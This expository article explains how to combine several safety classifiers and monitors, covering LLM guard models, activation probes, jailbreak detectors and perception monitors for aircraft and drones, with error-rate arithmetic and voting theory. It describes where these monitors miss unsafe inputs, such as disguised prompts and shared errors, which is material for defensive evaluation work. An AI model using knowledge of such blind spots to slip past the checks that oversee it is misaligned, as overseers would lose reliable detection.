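# Combining Several Safety Classifiers into One Decision

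## What a safety classifier is and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a program trained on examples to sort material into safe and unsafe. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers to catch harmful requests, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, before the model answers them, and harmful answers before the user sees them. Engineers who build self-driving cars and drones use similar programs to detect when the neural network that interprets camera images has probably made an error. Every such program mistakenly lets some dangerous cases through and stops some harmless ones. Programs built in different ways often make their mistakes on different cases, so developers run several and merge the results into a single decision. It is hard to judge whether the merged decision beats the best single program without knowing how the mistakes were counted.

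A detector is any method that examines an input, an output or a model's internal state and reports whether it looks unsafe. A safety classifier is a detector that learned this task from data.

### What detectors take in and what they return

A guard model is a language model trained to label text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) presents one that takes in a conversation together with written instructions, which contain the safety policy, a list of harm categories and the required answer format. It then generates a few words giving a verdict on the latest prompt or response (safe, controversial or unsafe) and the category of harm. A language model picks each word by giving every candidate a raw score. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn the raw scores z of just the words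 "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability that the text is unsafe, using the formula e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)).

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, which are the lists of numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe uses the activations at one middle layer, where there is one list for each token (a word or piece of a word). It multiplies each list by learned weights and averages the results into a single score. This takes very little extra computation, because the protected model computes the activations anyway.

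An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that are unlike a network's training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys designs for such detectors, including one that uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them from the compressed form. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well but may rebuild a street in thick fog badly if the training images held no fog, so the detector uses the size of the reconstruction error as its score. This score measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is only a proxy for danger. Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones cause the monitored network to make errors, so Ferreira and colleagues argue for judging these detectors by how well they catch that network's wrong predictions.

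A verifier takes the network itself and a precise statement about it, for instance that no change in brightness of up to 2% will stop the network from recognising a particular image as a stop sign. It returns a proof that the statement holds, a counterexample (a specific altered image that the network gets wrong), or no answer if time runs out. It does not return a score. A sound proof covers every brightness level in the range, which testing a sample of them cannot do. However, it covers only the written statement, so a proof about brightness gives no assurance about fog.

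### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them unsafe, and three hypothetical detectors examine them all. Detector A flags 90% of the unsafe inputs and 2% of the safe ones, B flags 80% and 1%, and C flags 70% and 1%. The counts for A alone are as follows.

| | Unsafe inputs | Safe inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| A passes | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
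| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that a detector flags, here 90 of 100. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that it doesn't flag, here 10 of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 198 of 9,900. Machine-learning papers usually call these the true-positive rate (or recall), the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, computes the false-negative and false-positive rates this way.

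The detection rate and the false-alarm rate have different denominators, and a good deal of confusion comes from forgetting it. A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds like a detector that is nearly always right when it raises an alarm. In fact A raises 288 alarms and 90 of them are right, which is 31%, fewer than a third. This share goes by the name of precision, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are unsafe. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

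precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also very small. Plain accuracy is misleading here because a program that never flags anything gets 99% of the 10,000 inputs right, while A gets 97.9%.

The effect is easy to miss in published results because test sets usually contain a far higher share of unsafe cases than real traffic does. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard model with a detection rate of 95.5%, a false-alarm rate of 4.0% and a precision of 95% on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for excessive caution. These figures imply that about 44% of the prompts are unsafe. On the 10,000 inputs above, the same guard with the same error rates would have a precision of about 19%.

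The error rates may also change, since a false-alarm rate is always measured on a particular collection of safe cases. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and, at the same setting, 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Neither figure is the one true rate, so a developer has to know what a system's users actually send to estimate how often it will raise false alarms.

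### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A detector that returns a score needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe cases but raises more false alarms, so choosing one means deciding how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their probe that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless prompts that look like attacks. Someone more worried about missed attacks would give them a higher weight, which could lead to a lower threshold for the same probe.

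A classifier's verdicts can also depend on a hidden threshold. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which a deployer can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team scored both modes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another dataset, Aegis, the same network scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The two datasets place the boundary between safe and unsafe differently, so a fixed threshold suits only one of them.

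Moving a threshold only works if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict were at zero or one. The guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false-alarm rate was held to 1%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest, showing all the trade-offs between the two. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

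AUROC is popular because nobody has to pick a threshold to compute it. That is also what is wrong with it. It averages over the whole curve, including stretches where the detector flags half of all harmless inputs and no one would run it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get a language model past its own refusals. On the model Llama-3 they compared a simple probe with MTK, a method that checks a prompt's activations, layer by layer, against those of stored safe and unsafe prompts. These are their averages over twelve families of attack:

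| | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% false-alarm budget | Detection rate, 1% false-alarm budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK has a higher AUROC than the probe and detects more attacks at the looser false-alarm budget, but it detects far fewer at the stricter one. The 1% figures are rough because they rest on only three false alarms in 500 prompts for MTK and two for the probe. But the gap in detection is wide, and detection can rise very steeply at low false-alarm rates. For one attack family on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate went from 11% to 100% as its false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

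AUROC doesn't detect drift, for the same reason. If every score rises by ten points, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but many more harmless inputs cross the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 such tests, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

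### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

In the example, B and C both flag 1% of safe inputs, but B catches ten more unsafe ones, so B is the better detector at that setting. Comparing A with B is harder because A catches ten more unsafe inputs but also raises 99 more false alarms. A may separate safe from unsafe inputs better, or its owner may just have set a lower threshold. Raising A's threshold until it also flags only 1% of safe inputs would show which is true. If A still catches more unsafe inputs than B, say 85, it is the better detector at that setting, but if it catches fewer, say 75, its lead came from the lower threshold.

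Comparing detectors without first equalising their false-alarm rates can reward a detector for flagging nearly everything. *REALIS* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-generated images, ran each program at its default threshold on a set of difficult images. The program with the second-highest F1 flagged 59% of the genuine photographs, while the program with the highest AUROC flagged fewer than 1% of them and ranked fifth by F1. F1 does not count the harmless cases that a detector correctly leaves alone. Many tables comparing guard models may have the same problem. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) compared 11 guard systems on 12 datasets by an averaged F1, without equalising their false-alarm rates, and six different systems came first on at least one dataset. Some of that variety probably reflects real strengths, but some may only reflect where each system sets its threshold.

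Detectors can be compared fairly by fixing either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate and comparing the other. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that harmless prompts dominate real traffic. Researchers on out-of-distribution detection often set each detector to catch 95% of the unusual cases and compare the false-alarm rates, a measure that *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes as common in the field. However, a weak detector may reach 95% detection only at a false-alarm rate that no user would tolerate.

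False-alarm rates that match in testing can differ in use. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated prompts, then ran MTK on prompts from real users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model. They estimate that chance alone would explain rates up to about 9%, because the thresholds were set on only 200 prompts.

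### Calibration

A well-calibrated detector gives scores that one can read as probabilities: of the verdicts it issues with 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it. If a guard issued all its verdicts at 95% confidence and got 80% of them right, its calibration error would be 15 points. (Engineers also say "calibrating" for the different job of setting a threshold on a sample of safe cases.)

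A classifier can rank inputs well and still be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had a calibration error of 34.9%. Some newer guards seem to have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) places WildGuard and Qwen3Guard among the strongest classifiers it tested but finds their confidence estimates less reliable than those of its own model. Poor calibration matters little for a detector that works alone, because users can set its threshold anywhere on the scale, but it matters much more when they average its scores with another detector's.

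### Ensembles, hybrid analyses and separate reports

An ensemble combines several detectors that check for the same thing. A, B and C form an ensemble if each classifies inputs as safe or unsafe, and each is then a member. A hybrid analysis combines different kinds of methods, such as a verifier's proof about a network, a batch of tests and a monitor that runs during use. Some systems have features of both. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitoring system that combines an autoencoder, which checks whether the camera image looks unusual, with a plausibility check on whether the network's predictions are consistent across space and time. Both parts monitor the system while it runs, as the members of an ensemble might, but they check for different things.

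In either case, the system needs a combination rule, the procedure that turns the members' outputs into one decision. For the same prompt, Opir, the guard family that Stepanov and Smechov built, can return a safe-or-unsafe label, a set of toxicity labels and a set of jailbreak labels. If the safety label is "safe" but the set of jailbreak labels is not empty, whoever runs the system still has to decide what happens to the prompt. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes another guard with a built-in rule, which computes the final verdict from the safety label and the harm-category label together. This rule was chosen because it gave the best average F1.

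A combined decision has its own detection rate and false-alarm rate, and one can fill in the same table for it as for A. When A, B and C are combined, the entries depend on the combination rule and on how often the three fail on the same inputs. Separate reports have no such table until someone decides what to do when they disagree. If a reviewer decides this case by case, the reviewer is the combination rule, and nobody has measured that reviewer's error rates.

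## Why one method of analysis is not enough

Running a second detector costs money and usually adds false alarms, so developers need a reason to expect something in return. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Every method of analysis has characteristic misses, meaning kinds of dangerous case that it tends to pass.
2. Different methods miss different cases.
3. Some combination rule can exploit the difference without an intolerable rise in false alarms or cost.

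In the example of 10,000 inputs, A misses 10 of the 100 unsafe ones and B misses 20. Suppose the system flags whatever either detector flags. If B catches all ten that A misses, the pair catches all 100. If A's ten misses are among B's 20, adding B catches no more unsafe inputs. A's detection rate is 90% and B's is 80% in both cases. A raises 198 false alarms and B raises 99, so the pair raises between 198 and 297, depending on how many they share.

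Developers usually measure how much each method misses by calculating its detection rate. They more often assume than test that different methods miss different cases, because the methods work differently. Anyone with labelled data can test this by counting how often two detectors fail on the same inputs. Finding out whether a combination rule can exploit the difference requires building the combination and comparing it with its best single detector at the same false-alarm rate. Much of the work on monitors for perception networks does not include this comparison.

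### What each kind of method misses

Testing can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. If a network handles 3,000 randomly chosen inputs without failing, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about one input in 1,000, and only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Engineers who test ordinary aviation software gain some assurance by also checking which parts of the program their tests ran, because untested code may do something nobody asked for. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argues that this check does not work for neural networks, because engineers cannot trace anything in a network's code back to a requirement. Researchers have invented substitutes that measure how much of a network the tests exercise. But neurons have no clear meaning as program variables do, so Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023),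 in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, warn that these measures may be unrelated to the property under test. Results also depend on the test setting. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests of the network alone had missed.

A proof avoids the sampling problem, but engineers first have to write down what they want to prove. They can do that for a change in brightness, but nobody has a formula over pixels that is true exactly when an image contains a pedestrian. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, connect this to the fact that developers train networks on labelled examples without formal requirements. Size is the other obstacle. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the tools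 that check whether small changes to an input can alter a network's output can handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of varying input dimensions. They concluded in 2023 that existing methods could not provide provable guarantees for safety-critical systems containing such networks, and proposed aiming for statistical guarantees instead.

An out-of-distribution detector can work perfectly and still pass a large number of errors. Ferreira and colleagues put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at close to 91%. The test photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs, so a detector that flagged only unfamiliar inputs would pass nearly all of the 9% that the network gets wrong. Other monitors for perception networks have different weaknesses, which Ferreira and colleagues describe roughly as follows. (Lidar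 is a scanner that measures distances with a laser.)

| What the monitor checks | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the raw image | Sensor defects, changes in light and weather | New kinds of object, familiar objects with unfamiliar features |
| The network's own confidence | Unfamiliar, degraded or maliciously altered images | Many of the network's actual errors |
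| Agreement with lidar or a second camera | Objects that the network misplaced or overlooked | Wrong labels on objects whose shape and position are right |

A guard model's verdicts depend on the policy it applies and the examples it was trained on. As Qwen3Guard's results on ToxicChat and Aegis showed, a setting that suits one dataset's policy may suit another's poorly. An input may also contain a kind of harm that was absent from the guard's training data, and because guard models tend to be overconfident, the score may not show that the verdict is unreliable.

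All this is good evidence that every method tends to miss particular kinds of cases. It also makes it plausible that different methods miss different cases, but does not establish this, since a network that reads camera images and a consistency check that relies on the same camera may both fail in thick fog.

### The case for diverse members

The idea of combining diverse programs is older than deep learning. In N-version programming, engineers write several versions of the same program, hope that the versions fail on different inputs, and use the majority output. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, proposed doing the same with neural networks in safety-related work and used fault diagnosis in a diesel engine as their case study. They noted that safety guidance for conventional software already recommended redundancy and diversity.

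They also graded how diverse a set of networks is on a given test set:

- **Level 1:** No input defeats more than one network, so a majority of three or more is always right.
- **Level 2:** Some inputs defeat several networks, but the majority is still always right.
- **Level 3:** The majority is sometimes wrong, but at least one network is right on every input.
- **Level 4:** Some inputs defeat every network.

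At Level 3, the networks miss different cases, but that isn't enough for a simple vote to be reliable. At least one network always gives the right answer, but the vote doesn't always select it. Selecting it requires a rule that gives more weight to the right network, and there may not be a good one. A set of networks can also drop to a lower level on inputs that the test set did not contain.

According to *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000), for an ensemble to be more accurate than any of its members, the members must each do better than guessing and must make different errors on new data. If 21 classifiers each err on 30% of cases, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong on about 2.6%. If they all err on the same cases, the vote is wrong on 30%, so the improvement comes entirely from the independence of their errors.

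He then gives three reasons why developers can often build a good ensemble in practice. The statistical reason is that when training data are scarce, many different classifiers fit the data equally well, and the developer cannot tell which will do best on new cases. Averaging several lowers the risk of picking a bad one.

Another reason is computational. Training improves a classifier in small steps, and it can get stuck where no small step helps even though a much better classifier exists. Combining several classifiers trained from different starting points may come closer to the best classifier than any one of them does alone.

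The last reason is representational. The right answer may be one that no single classifier of a given type can express, and a weighted sum of several can express more. Dietterich argues that this applies even to neural networks, which can in principle represent almost any function, because training on a finite set of examples stops once it has found a function that fits them. A network therefore reaches far fewer functions than it could represent.

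Making an ensemble's members more diverse can make them worse. Dietterich describes two attempts to create diversity by giving each network only some of the input features. One ensemble matched human experts at identifying volcanoes on Venus. In the other, which used sonar data, removing even a few features weakened the networks so much that their vote did poorly.

Dietterich's reasons apply most directly to an ensemble of classifiers trained for one task, such as several guard models. The case for a hybrid analysis differs somewhat, because a proof, a batch of tests and a monitor examine different things. For instance, a monitor can respond to an input that nobody foresaw, while a proof can cover a whole range of inputs before the system is switched on. Regulators also want several kinds of evidence. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking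 System* (He and Schumann) notes that European aviation guidelines set numerous assurance objectives for systems that use machine learning.

### Combined monitors for aircraft, drones and robots

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built four monitors around a neural network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway. Three of the monitors estimate the same distance by other means, and the fourth checks the network's input.

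| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time | By default |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time | When GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the input resembles the training data | To let the aircraft recover after slowing or halting |

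A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence instead of taking a vote, and another component tells the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The system uses only one distance estimate at a time, so the other monitors do little to catch errors that the selected one misses. They mainly keep some monitor available when GPS drops out, which spares the aircraft unnecessary stops on the runway. The monitors also depend on one another. The system resets the GPS position from the vision estimate and starts the inertial estimate from the better of the other two, so an error in one can spread to another.

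To demonstrate the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. It did so again with a network trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. These runs show that the design can work, but Cofer reports no detection or false-alarm rates and no comparison with the GPS monitor alone.

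*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) presents a system that finds a landing place for a drone that fails over a city. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the system looks for spots with no road, vehicle or building within a safety radius. The system uses a shrunken image because labelling the full-resolution one takes about a minute. Monitors then check the best spot, and if they reject it, they check the next best. If they reject every spot, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

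The simplest of the three monitors runs the network again at full resolution, but only on the patch around the candidate spot. The other two build on it. One handles pixels with substantial scores in several categories. It counts a pixel as safe if the likely categories are tree and person, since the designers consider both acceptable for a parachute landing, but rejects the spot if they are tree and road. The other uses Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the network several times with random parts switched off. It adds three standard deviations to each category's average score, so "road" remains a possibility when its score varies between runs.

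All three monitors use the network they are checking. The full-resolution patch gives one of them new information, but the other two mainly respond to the network's uncertainty. If the network confidently labelled a car park as grass at both resolutions, all three would probably accept the label.

Guerin and colleagues tested the system on 70 drone images and on altered copies that imitated camera defects, changes in outside conditions and problems with the drone's motion. They scored each landing spot the system chose against the true labels and gave the worst possible score to any spot that contained a road, vehicle or building. This test was a clear advance on their earlier paper, *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), which offered only preliminary, qualitative results for its monitor. They used the test to assess each of the three monitors, but their main claim is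 that the whole system "appears to be much safer" than opening the parachute immediately. Some of that advantage must come from looking for a landing place at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much the monitors contribute.

Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, combined two sources of doubt into a single number. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the sensor. They compute it by replacing every value inside the network with a mean and a variance, starting from the sensor's known noise, and carrying both through to the output. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, and they estimate it with Monte Carlo dropout. A network tends to learn redundant ways of handling common inputs, so switching parts of it off hardly changes its answer, whereas its answers to rare inputs vary a good deal. If run t of T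 gives the mean μₜ and the variance vₜ, and μ̄ is the average of the means, the total is

σ_total = (1/T) · Σ [vₜ + (μₜ − μ̄)²].

Suppose four runs predict steering angles of 8, 10, 10 and 12 degrees, with variances of 5, 4, 4 and 3. The average variance is 4 and the variance of the predictions is 2, so the total variance is 6, a standard deviation of about 2.4 degrees. A method that ignored either part would underestimate the uncertainty. The two parts also interact. Sensor noise affects each prediction μₜ, so a very noisy picture of a familiar scene can raise both.

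Loquercio and colleagues tested the method on predicting steering angles, predicting obstacle motion, recognising objects and controlling a quadrotor drone. They report accuracy up to 23% better than earlier methods, and say their experiments show why model uncertainty cannot be left out. This is some evidence that the combination works better than one part of it alone. However, 23% is the best case, and better predictions do not necessarily mean a higher detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. To use the total uncertainty as a detector, an engineer would still have to choose a threshold and measure the resulting errors.

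Ferreira and colleagues reviewed all three of these systems in their 2024 survey. They judged that the efficacy of the individual techniques was "still under examination" but that using them together "holds substantial promise". That promise was an expectation rather than a result, and they said that finding the best combination remained a challenge. Three of the five researchers had designed the drone monitors, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. The survey found that published experiments conflicted and used different evaluation methods, and it cited an earlier study by Ferreira in which several detectors did worse than their original papers had suggested.

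*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network that locates runway features in camera images and estimates the uncertainty of each location. A check adapted from one that GPS receivers use then flags locations that deviate from the runway's known shape by more than the estimated uncertainties can explain. This can expose a confident error that the uncertainty estimates alone would miss. It may not expose errors that are consistent with one another, as when the network shifts the whole runway sideways without changing its shape.

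### What extra members cost

Every added member needs computing power and maintenance, and may bring faults of its own. Ferreira and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may introduce a new bias if it learns different features than the network it monitors does. Ensembles of networks require several computations for each input, which is a problem on a vehicle that has to react quickly with limited power. Extra members can also raise the number of false alarms. The drone monitors sometimes reject a safe spot, and layered safeguards for language models may refuse harmless requests. False alarms are serious for the drone, because if the monitors reject every spot, it comes down by parachute over whatever is below.

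Cofer raises a more basic doubt about whether engineers can build monitors and backup systems that are easier to verify than the network itself. If they can't, they have added a second component that nobody can verify.

Designers can answer this objection by keeping the additions simple. Cofer's team based its monitors on traditional algorithms that engineers know how to verify, and generated the selector from a formal specification, together with a proof that the selector was correct. Guerin and colleagues saved time by re-examining only small patches of the image. Ferreira and colleagues add that a separate safety team can develop an external monitor later, without retraining the network.

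This reply is fairly convincing for taxiing, because GPS offers a simple and largely separate way to measure the quantity that the network estimates. However, the proof covers only the logic of the selector, not the accuracy of the GPS signal. The reply is less convincing for the drone, whose monitors all rely on the network they are supposed to check. Language-model safeguards are harder still, because no simple instrument measures whether a request is dangerous. The second detector is therefore often another trained model, whose errors may be just as hard to predict as those of the first.

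## Combining yes-or-no verdicts

When each classifier in an ensemble returns only a flag or a pass, the combination rule has little information to use. Three classifiers can produce only eight patterns of verdicts, and the rule specifies which patterns lead to a flag. The simplest rules depend only on how many classifiers flagged the input. Others give some classifiers more weight, which requires knowing or learning how reliable each one is.

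### Rules that count flags

Under the OR rule, the system flags an input if any member flags it. Under the AND rule, it flags an input only if all of them do. Both are special cases of a k-of-n rule, which flags an input when at least k of the n members flag it. For three members, OR is 1-of-3, a majority vote is 2-of-3 and AND is 3-of-3.

The error rates of these rules depend on how often the members fail together. The simplest assumption is conditional independence: among unsafe inputs, knowing that one member erred says nothing about whether another did, and the same holds among safe inputs. One can then multiply probabilities. Take detectors A, B and C from the earlier example, which miss 10%, 20% and 30% of unsafe inputs. OR misses an unsafe input only if all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006. It passes a safe input only if all three pass it, which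 happens with probability 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9605, so its false-alarm rate is 3.95%. If member i has detection rate dᵢ and false-alarm rate fᵢ, the combined rates D and F are

OR: D = 1 − Π(1 − dᵢ), F = 1 − Π(1 − fᵢ)

AND: D = Π dᵢ, F = Π fᵢ.

For 2-of-3, one adds up the patterns with at least two flags. Among unsafe inputs, all three detectors flag 50.4%, only A and B flag 21.6%, only A and C flag 12.6%, and only B and C flag 5.6%, which makes 90.2%. When all n members have the same detection rate d, the sum becomes a binomial formula,

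D = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · dʲ · (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The same formula with f in place of d gives F.

On the 10,000 inputs, 100 of them unsafe, the expected results are as follows.

| Rule | Unsafe inputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| OR | 99.4 | 391 | 20% |
| 2-of-3 | 90.2 | 5 | 95% |
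| AND | 50.4 | 0.02 | over 99.9% |

The OR rule misses almost no unsafe inputs but raises about twice as many false alarms as A alone. The AND rule misses half of the unsafe inputs, though it raises almost no false alarms. The 2-of-3 rule catches as many unsafe inputs as A and raises 5 false alarms instead of 198. This works because an unsafe input usually sets off at least two detectors, whereas a safe input that sets off one by accident rarely sets off another. If the same safe inputs tended to set off all three, most of this gain would disappear.

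An ensemble of equally good members needs at least three to get this kind of gain. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) proves this for independent sensors that all have false-alarm rate p and detection rate q. With two such sensors, OR raises both rates and AND lowers both. Flagging when both sensors flag and tossing a coin when they disagree gives a false-alarm rate of p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p and, by the same algebra, a detection rate of q, so the pair does exactly as well as one sensor. With three sensors, the 2-of-3 rule has a false-alarm rate of 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p if p is below one half, and a detection rate of 3q² − 2q³, which is higher than q if q is above one half. In the paper's four-sensor example, each sensor detects 95% of targets and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Flagging when at least two of the four sensors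 flag detects 99.95% of targets and has a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

That proof assumes the members' thresholds are fixed. Engineers can often adjust them, and the best setting depends on the rule. Suppose three independent members have equal false-alarm rates and the combination may flag at most 1% of safe inputs. Each member may then flag about 0.3% of safe inputs under OR, 5.9% under 2-of-3 and 21.5% under AND. AND did badly in the table partly because A, B and C had thresholds suited to working alone. A detector that may flag a fifth of all safe inputs could catch nearly every unsafe one, so three of them joined by AND might do very well. Which rule does best at a given false-alarm rate depends on the shape of each member's ROC curve.

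### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem is about a group choosing by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It has two conditions:

- **Competence:** Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
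- **Independence:** Whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether the others are.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

To see why, suppose two voters join an odd-sized group. They can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote. In that case, they correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right majority if both are wrong. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that the helpful change is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the harmful one, so adding voters helps when p is above one half and hurts when it is below. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 35.2% and about 25%.

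The jury theorem is easy to misapply to detectors, because a detector has two rates of being right, one for unsafe inputs and one for safe ones. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, Condorcet implicitly assumed that each juror was as likely to convict an innocent person as to free a guilty one. Few detectors have equal error rates like this. Suppose three independent detectors each catch 40% of unsafe inputs and flag 1% of safe ones. If one input in 100 is unsafe, each detector is right 98.4% of the time, which looks far better than chance, and a majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. Yet the vote catches only 35% of unsafe inputs, fewer than each detector catches alone, and a majority of eleven such detectors would catch only about 25%. Accuracy rises because the vote removes nearly all the false alarms, and safe inputs are so common that this outweighs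 the extra misses. An OR of the three detectors would catch 78% of unsafe inputs, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem that avoids this mistake. It requires each voter to be right more than half the time in every relevant state of the world, so a juror must do better than chance both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A detector meets this requirement only if its detection rate is above 50% and its false-alarm rate is below 50%.

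Independence is harder to secure. Jurors who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they have all heard the same misleading witness, and guard models trained on the same examples can share errors in a similar way. One could try to restore independence by considering each kind of input separately, assuming that the models' errors are independent within each kind. But the more narrowly the inputs are divided, the more likely the models are to do worse than chance on some kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

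Suppose that 90% of unsafe prompts are plainly worded and the rest are disguised. Each of three detectors catches 95% of the plain prompts and 20% of the disguised ones, or 87.5% overall, with independent errors within each group. A majority vote then catches 99.3% of the plain prompts and 10.4% of the disguised ones, or 90.4% overall. This is lower than the 95.7% we would calculate from the 87.5% figure alone if we assumed that errors were independent across all unsafe prompts. As more such detectors were added, the overall detection rate would approach 90%, because a majority vote would catch nearly every plain prompt and miss nearly every disguised one.

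This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia rejects Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are infallible but keeps the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. The weaker claim only requires voters to be competent more often than not. It is reasonable to hope that a set of guard models meets this condition, but meeting it doesn't ensure that their combined verdict is reliable on the kinds of input where they all do badly.

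Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally good. If one detector is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the best detector alone. Feld and Grofman showed by counterexample that adding a voter need not improve a majority vote, even when the new voter is more competent than the group's median member or than the majority itself.

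### Weighting verdicts when error rates are known

More accurate voters should get more weight, and if voters err independently, there is an exact formula for the best weights. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, showed that if the two options are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives a voter who is right with probability p a weight proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). *Ranking of weighted majority rules* credits Nitzan and Paroush with a 1982 proof of this result. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Outvoting the stronger voter would take six weaker ones in agreement, so a group with only two weaker voters should always follow the stronger one.

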